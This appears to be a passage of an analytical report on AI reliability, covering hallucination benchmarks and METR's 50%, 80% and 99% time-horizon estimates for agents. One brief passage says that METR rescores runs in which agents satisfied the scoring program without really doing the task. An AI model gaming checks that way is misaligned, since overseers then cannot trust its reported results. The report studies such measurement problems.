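On Vectara's original set of about 1,000 articles, models improved until the leaders' scores were too close for the test to separate them. Those scores don't form a single series, because Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* switched to a new version of the scoring model along the way. In late 2025, the company replaced the set with one of more than 7,700 articles. Some are far longer, up to 32,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), and about half are complex, such as a reference manual for an electronic device.

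Rates on the new set were much higher because the articles were harder. More surprisingly, the more capable models were not more faithful to the text. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released as its strongest model, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. One possible reason is that Vectara forbids models to infer anything or use outside knowledge, and models that reason at length may be more likely to break this rule.

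Error rates on SimpleQA show no smooth trend either. When OpenAI released the test in late 2024, its GPT-4o answered 38% of the questions correctly and 61% wrongly. In 2025 its o4-mini got 75% wrong, and a few months later GPT-5-thinking-mini got 26% wrong. The newer model made fewer errors because it declined to answer more often, but it got no more questions right than o4-mini. Later SimpleQA results are hard to interpret because the questions have been public since 2024 and may be in the models' training data.

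The best record is for the original version of AA-Omniscience, which ran from November 2025 until Artificial Analysis replaced it in October 2026. At launch, the most accurate model got 39% of questions right. The highest score on that measure was 57% by April 2026, as Artificial Analysis reported at the time, and 67% by early September. Jackson and colleagues had tested 36 models, and only three gave more right answers than wrong ones, so a model that refused every question would have come fourth.

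The table compares a 2025 model with a 2026 one from each of two developers. The later figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page in early September 2026. The page gives GPT-6 Astra's net score but not its share of right answers. That share was at most 65%, because GPT-6 Astra wasn't among the top three models on that measure and the third had 65%.

| Model | Right | False, as a share of all questions | AA-Omniscience rate |
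|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus (Anthropic, 2025) | 36% | 31% | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic, 2026) | 67% | 24% | about 73% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, 2025) | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) | at most 65% | at most 21% | at most 60% |

Both developers' newer models give fewer false answers, but Anthropic's hallucination rate rose. Fable 5.1 correctly answers nearly twice as many questions as Claude 4.1 Opus, but when it misses one, it is much more likely to give a false answer than to decline. Some of the rise may come from the odd property of the formula, because the questions the model still misses may be those where it is confidently mistaken. Even so, its better knowledge clearly hasn't led it to decline questions it can't answer.

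Google's hallucination rate, by contrast, fell sharply from one model to the next. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, had a net score of 13. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* puts its share of right answers 14 points above that of Grok 4, the previous leader. These figures imply about 53% right and 40% false answers, for a hallucination rate of roughly 85%. The rate for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 38 percentage points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. The successor can't have been much more knowledgeable, since Gemini 3 Pro was still among the three most knowledgeable models in April and the successor wasn't. Such a large drop with so little new knowledge is hard to explain unless Google trained the model to abstain more often, though developers seldom describe how they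 do this.

OpenAI seems to have done something similar with GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives it the same overall score as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while LeMagIT's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports a significant reduction in hallucinations. OpenAI's own measure also fell between the two models, but the company revised the figures after launch. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared archived copies of the launch announcement and found that, within a few hours, GPT-6 Astra's rate changed from 4.2% to 2% and its predecessor's from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates. The newer model's rate was lower by a factor of about three in the original figures and nearly five in the revised ones. Rates on AA-Omniscience are much higher, but they don't contradict these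 figures, because that test asks harder questions and leaves out right answers when calculating the rate.

Leaked questions, newer training data and changes in grading probably explain little of the gains on AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis published 600 of the 6,000 original questions, so developers could have trained on them. The new version drops those 600 and the questions that had become too easy, yet Fable 5.1 got 68% right on it, against 67% on the old one. The versions aren't strictly comparable, but leaked questions can't explain much of its score. Fewer than 2% of the original questions depended on information from 2025, so newer training data is also an unlikely explanation. The grading model changed too, most recently in August, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found that updating several of its graders moved most models' overall scores by less than a point.

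### What web search changes

All the AA-Omniscience figures are for models working from memory. Many models can also search the web or a company's files, and arbitrary facts are then no longer a special problem. An invoice agent doesn't need to remember a credit note's number if it can look it up in the ledger. Google's FACTS tests cover several kinds of factual accuracy, and Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that search tools help. It also advises caution about the rankings until researchers without ties to an AI company repeat the work.

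Search helps only if the model recognises that it needs to look something up. Jackson and colleagues point out that models that poorly detect gaps in their knowledge sometimes search when they don't need to and fail to search when they do. A model also needs some knowledge to search well. *AA-Omniscience* (Artificial Analysis, 2025) gives the example of a question about MCP, a standard for connecting AI models to other software. A model that doesn't recognise the abbreviation might search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead of "Model Context Protocol". If the search finds nothing useful, the model must still either guess or admit that it doesn't know, with the same incentives as before.

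Once the model has found the right document, it still has to report the contents faithfully, which is what Vectara measures. Vectara scores each summary as a whole, so a rate above 10% is less bad than a similar rate for answers from memory. If a summary makes 20 separate claims and 10% of summaries contain an error, only about one claim in 200 is false. This figure is rough because it assumes that errors are independent and that one false claim is enough to fail a summary. It still suggests that models are far more reliable when summarizing a document than when answering from memory.

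This fits the view that reliability limits on automation will ease unevenly, with factual errors fading first where a model can look up the answer. But it is evidence of how common errors are, not how fast they are falling. An error rate of one in 200 may also be too high for a long document. In one test of legal work, Artificial Analysis gives no credit for a document that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement.

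### What abstention costs

A model that declines more often will sometimes decline a question it would have got right. Alongside the 2025 paper, OpenAI published a comparison of two models on SimpleQA. In it, o4-mini declined 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong, while GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. A ranking by right answers alone would put o4-mini first, even though GPT-5-thinking-mini gave 49 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and only two fewer right ones. They are different models, so the comparison doesn't measure the trade-off exactly, but declining more often looks well worth it.

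Caution seems to sacrifice more right answers among the leading models of 2026. Gemini 4 Carbon gives about nine fewer right answers per 100 questions than Fable 5.1, and about 17 fewer false ones. If declining to answer does no harm, Gemini 4 Carbon is the better choice whenever a false answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Invoice work easily meets that condition. Some of the nine-point gap probably reflects what the models know rather than how cautious they are, so caution itself may sacrifice fewer right answers than the gap suggests.

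Declining to answer still creates work when a person has to take over. Gemini 4 Carbon would leave up to 37 questions in 100 unanswered, compared with about ten for Fable 5.1. A low hallucination rate means little without the share of questions that a model answers correctly, because a model can have a very low rate when it hardly answers anything. The lowest rate on the September results page was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model with little knowledge.

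Even Gemini 4 Carbon's answers are wrong about 7% of the time on this test, too often for a company to stop checking them if its real questions were as hard. OpenAI's share of false answers fell from 49% to at most 21% in about a year, and at that pace it would reach 1% in roughly another four years. Anthropic's fell from 31% to 24% over a similar period, and at that pace it would take about 13 more years to reach 1%. Two models from each company give only a very rough trend, but both estimates fall within the twenty-year cutoff between a temporary limit and a lasting one.

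The slower estimate also assumes that Anthropic's models keep guessing as they do now. Google nearly halved its hallucination rate in one model update, without the model learning much more. Other developers could presumably do the same if their customers accepted hearing "I don't know" more often.

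## Whether agents' 80% horizon keeps pace with their 50% horizon

On METR's tests, the 80% horizon has so far grown almost as fast as the 50% horizon and trails it by roughly a year. The gap between them seemed to widen in late 2025, but the way METR fits its curves may explain much of that.

### From test runs to a horizon

METR first hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on the tasks. It gives them the same instructions as the agents and asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, a kind of average that one very slow attempt doesn't distort much. If nobody tried or finished a task, a researcher estimates its length.

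A task has to be a single piece of work. Debugging a system in which each fix exposes another fault can be one long task. METR would not count reconciling 1,000 invoices at six minutes each as a 100-hour task, because it is a six-minute task done 1,000 times.

METR then runs the agent on every task, usually six or eight times, and scores each run as a pass or a fail. Staff also look for runs in which the agent satisfied the scoring program without really doing the task, and rescore them.

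The last step is to fit a *logistic curve*, which is S-shaped, to the agent's results. The curve relates the chance of success to the logarithm of task length, so each doubling of length is an equal step. Two numbers define it. The first, h, is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%, which is the 50% horizon. The second, β, is the slope, or how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. A March 2026 note by METR on its statistical assumptions gives the horizon at any success rate p:

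*horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)*

At 50% success the bracket equals 1, so the horizon is h. At 80% the bracket equals 1/4, so if β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. A smaller β makes the curve flatter and the fraction smaller.

Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon (h) of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, roughly a tenth as long. That implies a β of about 0.6, which means the predicted success rate rises slowly as tasks get shorter. The rate is 50% for a twelve-hour task, 60% at six hours, 70% at three hours, and 78% at an hour and a half.

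METR calculates both the 50% and 80% horizons from the same curve, fitted to a single set of results. Anything that tilts the curve therefore moves them in opposite directions.

### How fast the 50% horizon has grown

METR found in its original March 2025 paper that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, it released Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded the task set from 170 to 228 tasks (METR, 2026). The doubling time over the whole period stayed the same, at 196 days, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 (95% interval: 107 to 161) and 89 days for models released since 2024.

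Part of that acceleration came from the choice of tasks. On the old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new set lowered the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which steepens the trend between them. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

METR's latest update, from November 2026, includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, citing the news site The Information. It also reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

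The update was overdue because the older tasks had become too easy. None takes a person more than 30 hours, and only 31 take eight hours or more. People had completed just five of those 31 under timed conditions, and the other lengths were estimates. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A month later, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, then Anthropic's newest model, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't put an upper limit on what the model could do.

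### Comparing the two horizons model by model

METR says the trends at 50% and 80% are "very similar" and expects the same at higher success rates, although it has not measured a 99% horizon. Its published estimates for individual models match this pattern less closely.

| Model | Released | Task set | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 50% horizon ÷ 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.1 | 3.5 min | 37 sec | 5.7 |
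| o3 | April 2025 | 1.0 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.0 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 1.0 | 4 h 49 min | just under 30 min | about 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, first estimate | February 2026 | 1.1 | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, corrected | February 2026 | 1.1 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 10.3 |

For more than two years the 50% horizon was about five times the 80% horizon. GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons were each about a quarter longer than the previous best. The figures for GPT-5 and o3 come from METR's report at GPT-5's launch, which the forum user tdo (2025) summarised in *tdko's Shortform*.

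Claude Opus 4.5 did not fit this pattern, as its 50% horizon was more than twice GPT-5's but its 80% horizon was only a few minutes longer. Taken at face value, these figures mean that Opus 4.5 could sometimes do much harder tasks than GPT-5 but was hardly more dependable on easier ones. That would support the view that reliability lags behind ability.

But one model is weak evidence. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from under two hours to 21 hours, so the jump could have been largely luck. The 80% horizon also started rising again soon afterwards, to over an hour for Opus 4.6, although some of that gain may come from the new task set. By April 2026, according to Todd's review of forecasts, the best 80% horizon had reached three hours. If the 50% horizon had still been ten times as long, it would have been 30 hours, about the length of the longest task in the set, which is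 why the comparison can't go much beyond Opus 4.6 on the old tasks.

Over a longer period the difference in growth is modest. In METR's February 2026 figures, which use the same tasks and method for both models, the 50% horizon grew about 250-fold from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6 and the 80% horizon about 100-fold. Over 35 months, that is a doubling every 4.4 months for the 50% horizon and every 5.2 months for the 80% horizon. Two models are too few to establish a precise trend, and the first estimate for Opus 4.6 had the widest gap between the two horizons, so the true difference in growth may well be smaller.

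An employer may care more about how long the 80% horizon takes to reach the level of an earlier 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour in February 2025, and Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about an hour a year later. GPT-5's 50% horizon, on the current task set, was about three and a half hours in August 2025, and the best 80% horizon reached three hours eight months later. The delay was no more than about a year in either case, and these two cases show no sign that it is getting longer.

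### How failures on easy tasks bend the curve

The wide gap for Opus 4.6 depends heavily on a handful of failures on very short tasks. METR fits the curve that makes the agent's actual results most probable. With this method, a failure counts ten times as much on a task where the curve predicts 99.9% success as on one where it predicts 50%. Agents occasionally fail tasks that would take a person a few minutes or less. A steep curve assigns those failures almost no probability, so the best fit is a flatter curve, which puts the 80% horizon too low and the 50% horizon too high.

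METR demonstrated this by altering Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results are at least as good as the real ones on every task, yet the 50% horizon fell from twelve hours to nine, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon dropped from ten to between four and five, close to the ratios for o3 and GPT-5.

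Agents do fail on short tasks, and an accounts manager would be right to worry about that. But a small chance of a blunder on any task, however easy, is a different problem from reliability that falls steadily as tasks get longer. A logistic curve can't represent such blunders separately, so they appear in the fit as a decline in reliability with task length.

METR therefore tried about ten other ways of fitting the data. One multiplied every predicted success rate by 0.995, so that even a trivial task carried a one in 200 risk of failure. METR chose that figure in light of research finding that people fail at trivial tasks about once in 100 to 200 attempts. Other methods used curves that allowed for more surprising failures, or averaged the results of tasks of similar length. For recent models, reasonable alternatives cut the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

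Not every alternative to the standard logistic curve closes the gap. A method that smooths the results locally, without assuming an overall shape, gives Opus 4.6 an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 7 minutes, almost the same as the standard curve does. This is some evidence that the one-hour figure isn't just a product of the logistic formula. The safest estimate is that Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was roughly one to two hours.

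Until March 2026, a mistake in METR's calculation also widened the gap between the two horizons. The calculation penalized steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too flat. Removing the penalty lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 14.5 hours to 12 and raised its 80% horizon by several minutes. This explains why the last two rows of the table differ even though the agent's test results were the same in both.

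### Do agents really have different slopes?

Whether the 80% horizon keeps pace with the 50% horizon depends on β. If β is the same for every agent, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so the two grow at the same rate. If β falls from one generation to the next, that fraction shrinks.

METR tested whether it was worth estimating a separate slope for each agent. It left out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted the curve to the rest and used it to predict the agent's success on the missing family. Of the methods it tried, a logistic curve with one slope shared by every agent predicted best. With that curve, Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of a little over eight hours and an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half, a ratio of about five.

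This is the best argument against a widening gap, but it doesn't prove that all agents have the same slope. With so few tasks, each agent's estimated slope is noisy, and a shared slope may predict better just because it avoids that noise. The test could also miss a slow decline in β. It does show that the differences in the table are too uncertain to support the claim that reliability is falling behind.

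Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned a different part of the method, METR's assumption that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They reanalysed the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks using a spline, a flexible curve whose shape is fitted to the data. Difficulty for AI was almost flat for tasks between two and 30 minutes long and rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

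This flat stretch affects the comparison because the two horizons cross it at different times. In 2025 the leading 50% horizons were already well past it, while the leading 80% horizons were still between 20 and 30 minutes. Where success hardly changes with task length, a small change in an agent's success rate can move its 80% horizon a long way, so Opus 4.5's apparent stall at just under half an hour is hard to interpret. The flat stretch also means that the later rise from half an hour to three hours probably reflects more real improvement than the same sixfold rise would have lower down.

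The spline predicted results on unseen task families better than the straight-line assumption did, around both the 50% and 80% horizons. Most of the improvement was for weaker models, with 50% horizons of two to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide, so the reanalysis barely changes Opus 4.6's figures. It also doesn't contradict the claim that capability has grown exponentially.

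Nguyen and Fithian also found that repeated runs provide less information than their number suggests. All of an agent's runs on a given task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Running one task six times is therefore a poor substitute for running six different tasks. They also warn that longer tasks may not follow the pattern of the existing ones. There could be another flat stretch somewhere beyond 30 hours, so the 3.6-month doubling time in the November update calls for some caution.

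### Errors in the human times

The horizons also depend on METR's rough figures for how long each task takes a person. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four.

Random errors of this kind make the gap between the two horizons look wider than it is. METR overestimated the length of a disproportionate share of the tasks with the longest recorded times, which inflates the best agents' 50% horizon. A few tasks recorded as short are really long, and failures on those lower the 80% horizon.

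Nobody can remove the noise directly, so METR added more, measured how far the horizons moved, and extrapolated back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, this gave a 50% horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 16 minutes, a ratio of six. However, for the best models, the correction to the 50% horizon could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

The choice of tasks can matter as much as their lengths. About 15% of the tasks are public, and without them Opus 4.6's 50% horizon falls by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop comes from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.5 failed one of these every time, while Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores are legitimate. Leaving out the public tasks also lowers the 80% horizon, to about 50 minutes, so unlike the other adjustments,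 this one doesn't show that the agent was more dependable than the headline figure suggests.

The growth rate is much less sensitive to errors in the human times than the horizons themselves are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, published in November 2026 by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler, redid the calculation with the uncertainty in those times included. METR's averages leave out people who tried a task and failed, and counting them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

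If every recorded time is too short by the same factor, every agent's horizon is too short by that factor, but the rate of growth and the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons don't change. The trend would be wrong only if the error differed between short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler points out that this could happen if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. The recorded times for long tasks would then be shorter than if the people who did the easy tasks had done them, and the true horizon would be growing faster than METR estimates. Testing this would take data that METR has not published.

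### How long the 80% horizon takes to catch up

At the November rate of 3.6 months per doubling, the 80% horizon trails the 50% horizon by about eight months if the 50% horizon is five times as long, and by about a year if it is ten times as long. The disputed choice of how to fit Opus 4.6's curve therefore changes the lag by less than four months.

If the 80% horizon kept growing more slowly than the 50% horizon, the delay would be longer, but still modest at this success rate. Starting from Opus 4.6's 1 hour 10 minutes in February 2026, the 80% horizon would have to double about five times to reach a 40-hour working week. It would get there around the end of 2027 if it doubled every 4.4 months, as the 50% horizon did, and in spring 2028 at the 5.2 months calculated for the 80% horizon. The three-hour horizon of April 2026 was ahead of both schedules.

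By the twenty-year test, requiring 80% success only temporarily limits the automation of well-specified software tasks, even if the 80% horizon grows more slowly than the 50% horizon. However, 80% is a lenient threshold, since an agent at its 80% horizon still fails one task in five.

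## What the evidence says about 99% success

Nobody has measured a 99% time horizon for a leading agent, so any figure is an extrapolation. For an agent with a 50% horizon of twelve hours, reasonable curves put the 99% horizon between about 20 seconds and ten minutes. At the latest doubling time, this thirtyfold range equals only about a year and a half of progress. Whether the 99% horizon grows along with the 50% horizon matters much more, and the evidence on that is mixed.

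### Why METR publishes no 99% horizon

METR explains that measuring a 99% horizon accurately would take many more tasks, and that these would have to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to time people doing them. In a January 2026 METR note, Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the original time-horizon paper, estimated that each band of task length would need about 300 highly diverse tasks. METR's set at the time had only about 170 tasks across all lengths.

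Testing whether an agent succeeds more than 99% of the time takes hundreds of tasks. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 74% chance of completing 30 tasks without a failure, so a perfect score on 30 tasks is weak evidence of a lower failure rate. With 300 tasks, that chance drops to 5%.

The tasks also have to be almost free of faults. If 2% of them are broken or wrongly scored, even a perfect agent gets only 98%, and every agent's 99% horizon comes out as zero.

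METR expects the true 99% horizon to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons, which doubled every 212 and 213 days in the original data. This is a reasonable guess, but it goes far beyond the evidence, because moving from 80% to 99% success requires cutting failures by a factor of 20, compared with a factor of 2.5 for moving from 50% to 80%.

### Half-lives and compounding errors

Estimating a 99% horizon without measuring it requires an assumption about how agents fail. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, borrowed a method from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long patients live or machines last. He assumed that an agent's *hazard rate*, the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task given no failure so far, stays constant throughout the task. Ord measures these stretches by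 the time a person would need, as METR does for its horizons.

With a constant hazard, success decays like a radioactive substance, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. For a task of length t and a 50% horizon of h:

*chance of success = 0.5^(t/h)*

An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work therefore has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

One explanation for such a pattern is that errors compound, as in the eight-step invoice job. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time, and it needs 99.99% per step to reach 99% overall. Halving the error rate per step doubles the number of steps an agent can complete at any given success rate.

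Under a constant hazard, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. Each further nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by ten. With horizons doubling every seven months, Ord calculated that the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon, and that each further nine would take two more years. At the recent rate of 3.6 months per doubling, the delay shrinks to just under two years for the 99% horizon and about one more year for each further nine.

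The calculation for 100 steps assumes that errors go uncorrected. If three agents attempt each step and the majority decides, a 1% error rate per step falls to about 0.03%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 97%. This works only if the agents' errors are independent. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed a million steps by splitting the task into the smallest possible pieces and correcting errors along the way. The result shows that errors don't inevitably compound, at least in a task that can be split this way.

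### Does the hazard fall as a task goes on?

Ord's curve fitted METR's data on agents about as well as METR's own curve did, but it fitted the data on people less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, their success rate on twelve-hour tasks would be about 6%, but it was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at recovering from mistakes, or that the data may mix people of different ability.

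In January 2026, Gus Hamilton tried a more flexible curve, the *Weibull*, on the same kind of data. It adds one number, the shape k, which lets the hazard change during a task:

*chance of success = 0.5^((t/h)^k)*

The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1, as it does for an ageing machine. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every agent, with many near 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. More capable models had a lower hazard overall, but k showed no clear improvement with model size.

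This changed Ord's mind. In February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he wrote that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate. The shape parameter persuaded him because it was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone wasn't enough, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits better. For a given 50% horizon, a lower shape parameter means more success on very long tasks but less on short ones, so the 99% horizon is shorter than his earlier model implied.

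The human figure is a reason not to take this calculation too literally. With a shape parameter of 0.37, a person with a 50% horizon of twelve hours would have a 99% horizon of about half a second, which is implausible because just reading the instructions takes longer. The curve may fit people's success on tasks of an hour or a day quite well but be badly wrong for tasks of a minute.

METR's own curve, the *log-logistic*, is just as hard to rule out. Hamilton compared the two curves for 14 models, and each did better for seven. They are nearly the same between 20% and 80% success, where the data are most informative, but differ more outside that range. Ord reports that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long with the Weibull as with the log-logistic. He slightly prefers the Weibull because it seemed more plausible to him before he saw the data, but he calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

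The size of that gap depends on which curve is fitted. A Weibull curve with a shape parameter of 0.6 and a log-logistic curve that give the same task lengths at 50% and 80% success differ only about twofold in task length at 99%.

Hamilton estimated that telling the curves apart at failure rates of around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. It should be far easier at 99% success. If Ord's factor of 20 is right, then at the task length where the log-logistic curve predicts 99% success, a Weibull with a shape of 0.6 predicts about 94%. About a hundred varied tasks of that length, without errors in them, would probably be enough to show which curve fits better. But METR mostly designs tasks that models can't do yet, so it has had little reason to build such a set.

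### Easy and hard tasks of the same length

A Weibull curve with a shape below 1 could fit the data well even if agents don't become less likely to fail as they work through a task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The hazard, or rate of failure, is constant within each task. The average success rate is 72% on one-hour tasks, 56% on two-hour tasks, 41% on four-hour tasks and 29% on eight-hour tasks. It falls by more than a fifth between one hour and two, but by only about 8% per hour between four and eight, because almost all the remaining successes are on easy tasks. A single curve fitted to these averages would show a falling hazard.

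Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that it affects the whole method, because any log-logistic curve as flat as those of most recent models could come from a mixture of tasks, each with a constant or even rising hazard.

Running the same task twice can help show whether the hazard changes within a task. If the hazard is constant within each task, and tasks of every length have the same mix of difficulty, then two successes on a one-hour task are exactly as likely as one success on a two-hour task. If the hazard rises within a task, the equivalent single task is shorter than two hours. Zhao estimates about 1 hour 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which implies a shape of about 1.9 within each task.

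This evidence for a rising hazard is suggestive but fragile. On METR's older task set, the results for all five leading models ruled out a constant or falling hazard under Zhao's assumptions, even when Zhao compared only runs that started at different times. On the newer set, the results for nine of ten models did so when Zhao used all pairs of runs, but none did when the analysis included only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. A shape above 1 might also mean only that task difficulty grows faster than the time people need. Separating the two explanations would require testing the same task at several lengths.

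Studies that follow agents step by step also suggest that the risk of failure rises during a run. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that this risk accelerated during long runs, and that performance could collapse within as few as 16 steps when agents directed their own work. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), by Sinha and colleagues, describes a likely mechanism called *self-conditioning*, in which a model's earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. For example, an agent might make an overlong plan after an error and then repeat the same useless action. When they examined failures by hand, they found this pattern in roughly 20% of failures on a test of general research questions, 33% in a simulated online shop and 48% in simulated household tasks. They warn that judging whether a step was correct is subjective.

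*Beyond pass@1* (2026) likewise found that reliability fell faster with task length than it would if errors were independent. It attributes this to positive correlation between errors, but correlation alone would have the opposite effect. If the average error rate per step stays the same and errors cluster in the same runs, more runs finish without any errors. Reliability would fall faster than with independent errors only if the error rate rose during a run, as it does with self-conditioning.

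For a given 50% horizon, a hazard that rises during each task would make agents more reliable on short tasks. If the shape within each task is about 1.9, the 99% horizon for tasks of a given difficulty is about a tenth of the 50% horizon, compared with less than a thousandth if the shape is 0.6. If the hazard does rise, the tiny overall 99% horizon would come mainly from a minority of hard tasks, and a company that could recognise those tasks beforehand could rely on an agent for far longer work.

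Researchers disagree about how much these hard tasks lower the average. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (February 2026), Jonas Moss estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon at 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length, but about 48 seconds for a task chosen at random. METR's figure was 15 minutes. In the comments, METR staff replied that their curve already averages over easy and hard tasks, and Moss withdrew his claim that it describes only typical ones. A statistician working with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss had treated errors in the estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty.

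### From a twelve-hour horizon to a 99% one

A hypothetical agent has a 50% horizon of twelve hours. Under a constant hazard, its 99% horizon is ln(0.99) ÷ ln(0.5) ≈ 0.0145 times as long, or about ten minutes. Under a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6, the multiplier is 0.0145^(1/0.6) ≈ 0.00086, which gives about 37 seconds. The last row uses a log-logistic curve with a slope of 0.6, close to the one METR fitted for Claude Opus 4.6.

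| Curve | 99% horizon now | Time until it reaches one hour, doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 10 minutes | 9 months | 18 months |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 37 seconds | 24 months | 46 months |
| Log-logistic, slope 0.6 | 20 seconds | 27 months | 52 months |

At the faster rate, the 99% horizon would reach 40 hours, a full working week, in a little over two years under the constant-hazard model and about three and a half years under the Weibull model. Each additional nine of reliability (99.9%, then 99.99%) would add about 12 months under the constant-hazard model and 20 months under the Weibull.

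All these waits assume that the curve keeps its shape as agents improve. In the version of his paper published by the research organisation Forethought (2025), Ord points out that if the hazard falls by some factor at every point in a task, every horizon grows by that factor. Conversely, the horizons can all grow by the same factor only if the hazard falls equally throughout the task. A demanding threshold then adds a fixed number of doublings to the wait, however low the 99% horizon is today. Moss found the same for an 80% horizon of one month. Counting hard tasks fully delayed its projected arrival by 11 to 20 months, depending on the assumed growth trend.

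If the curve's shape stays fixed, then, a high threshold only delays automation. The threshold could become a ceiling if the curve flattened as agents improved, so that they got better at long tasks without becoming more reliable on short ones. A Weibull shape parameter of 0.6 would have to fall to 0.55 during the next doubling of the 50% horizon, and to 0.3 after ten doublings, to keep the 99% horizon from growing. The threshold could also become a ceiling if there were an *error floor*, a rate of failure that remains on even the easiest tasks.

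### Are the curves getting flatter?

Hamilton's shape values are evidence against a steady decline. Ord noted that they clustered around 0.6 and hardly changed as models improved, while nearly all the progress came from a lower hazard throughout the task. But that comparison predates METR's results for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest models in Zhao's analysis have noticeably flatter curves.

The table below uses Zhao's estimates for seven of the ten leading models on METR's 228 tasks. Zhao's method differs from METR's, so the 50% horizons don't match METR's own. The last column is calculated from the other two using METR's formula.

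| Model | 50% horizon | Slope | Implied 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 h 40 min | 0.95 | 48 seconds |
| o3 | 3 h 8 min | 0.90 | 70 seconds |
| GPT-5 | 4 h 1 min | 0.79 | 44 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 54 min | 0.80 | 57 seconds |
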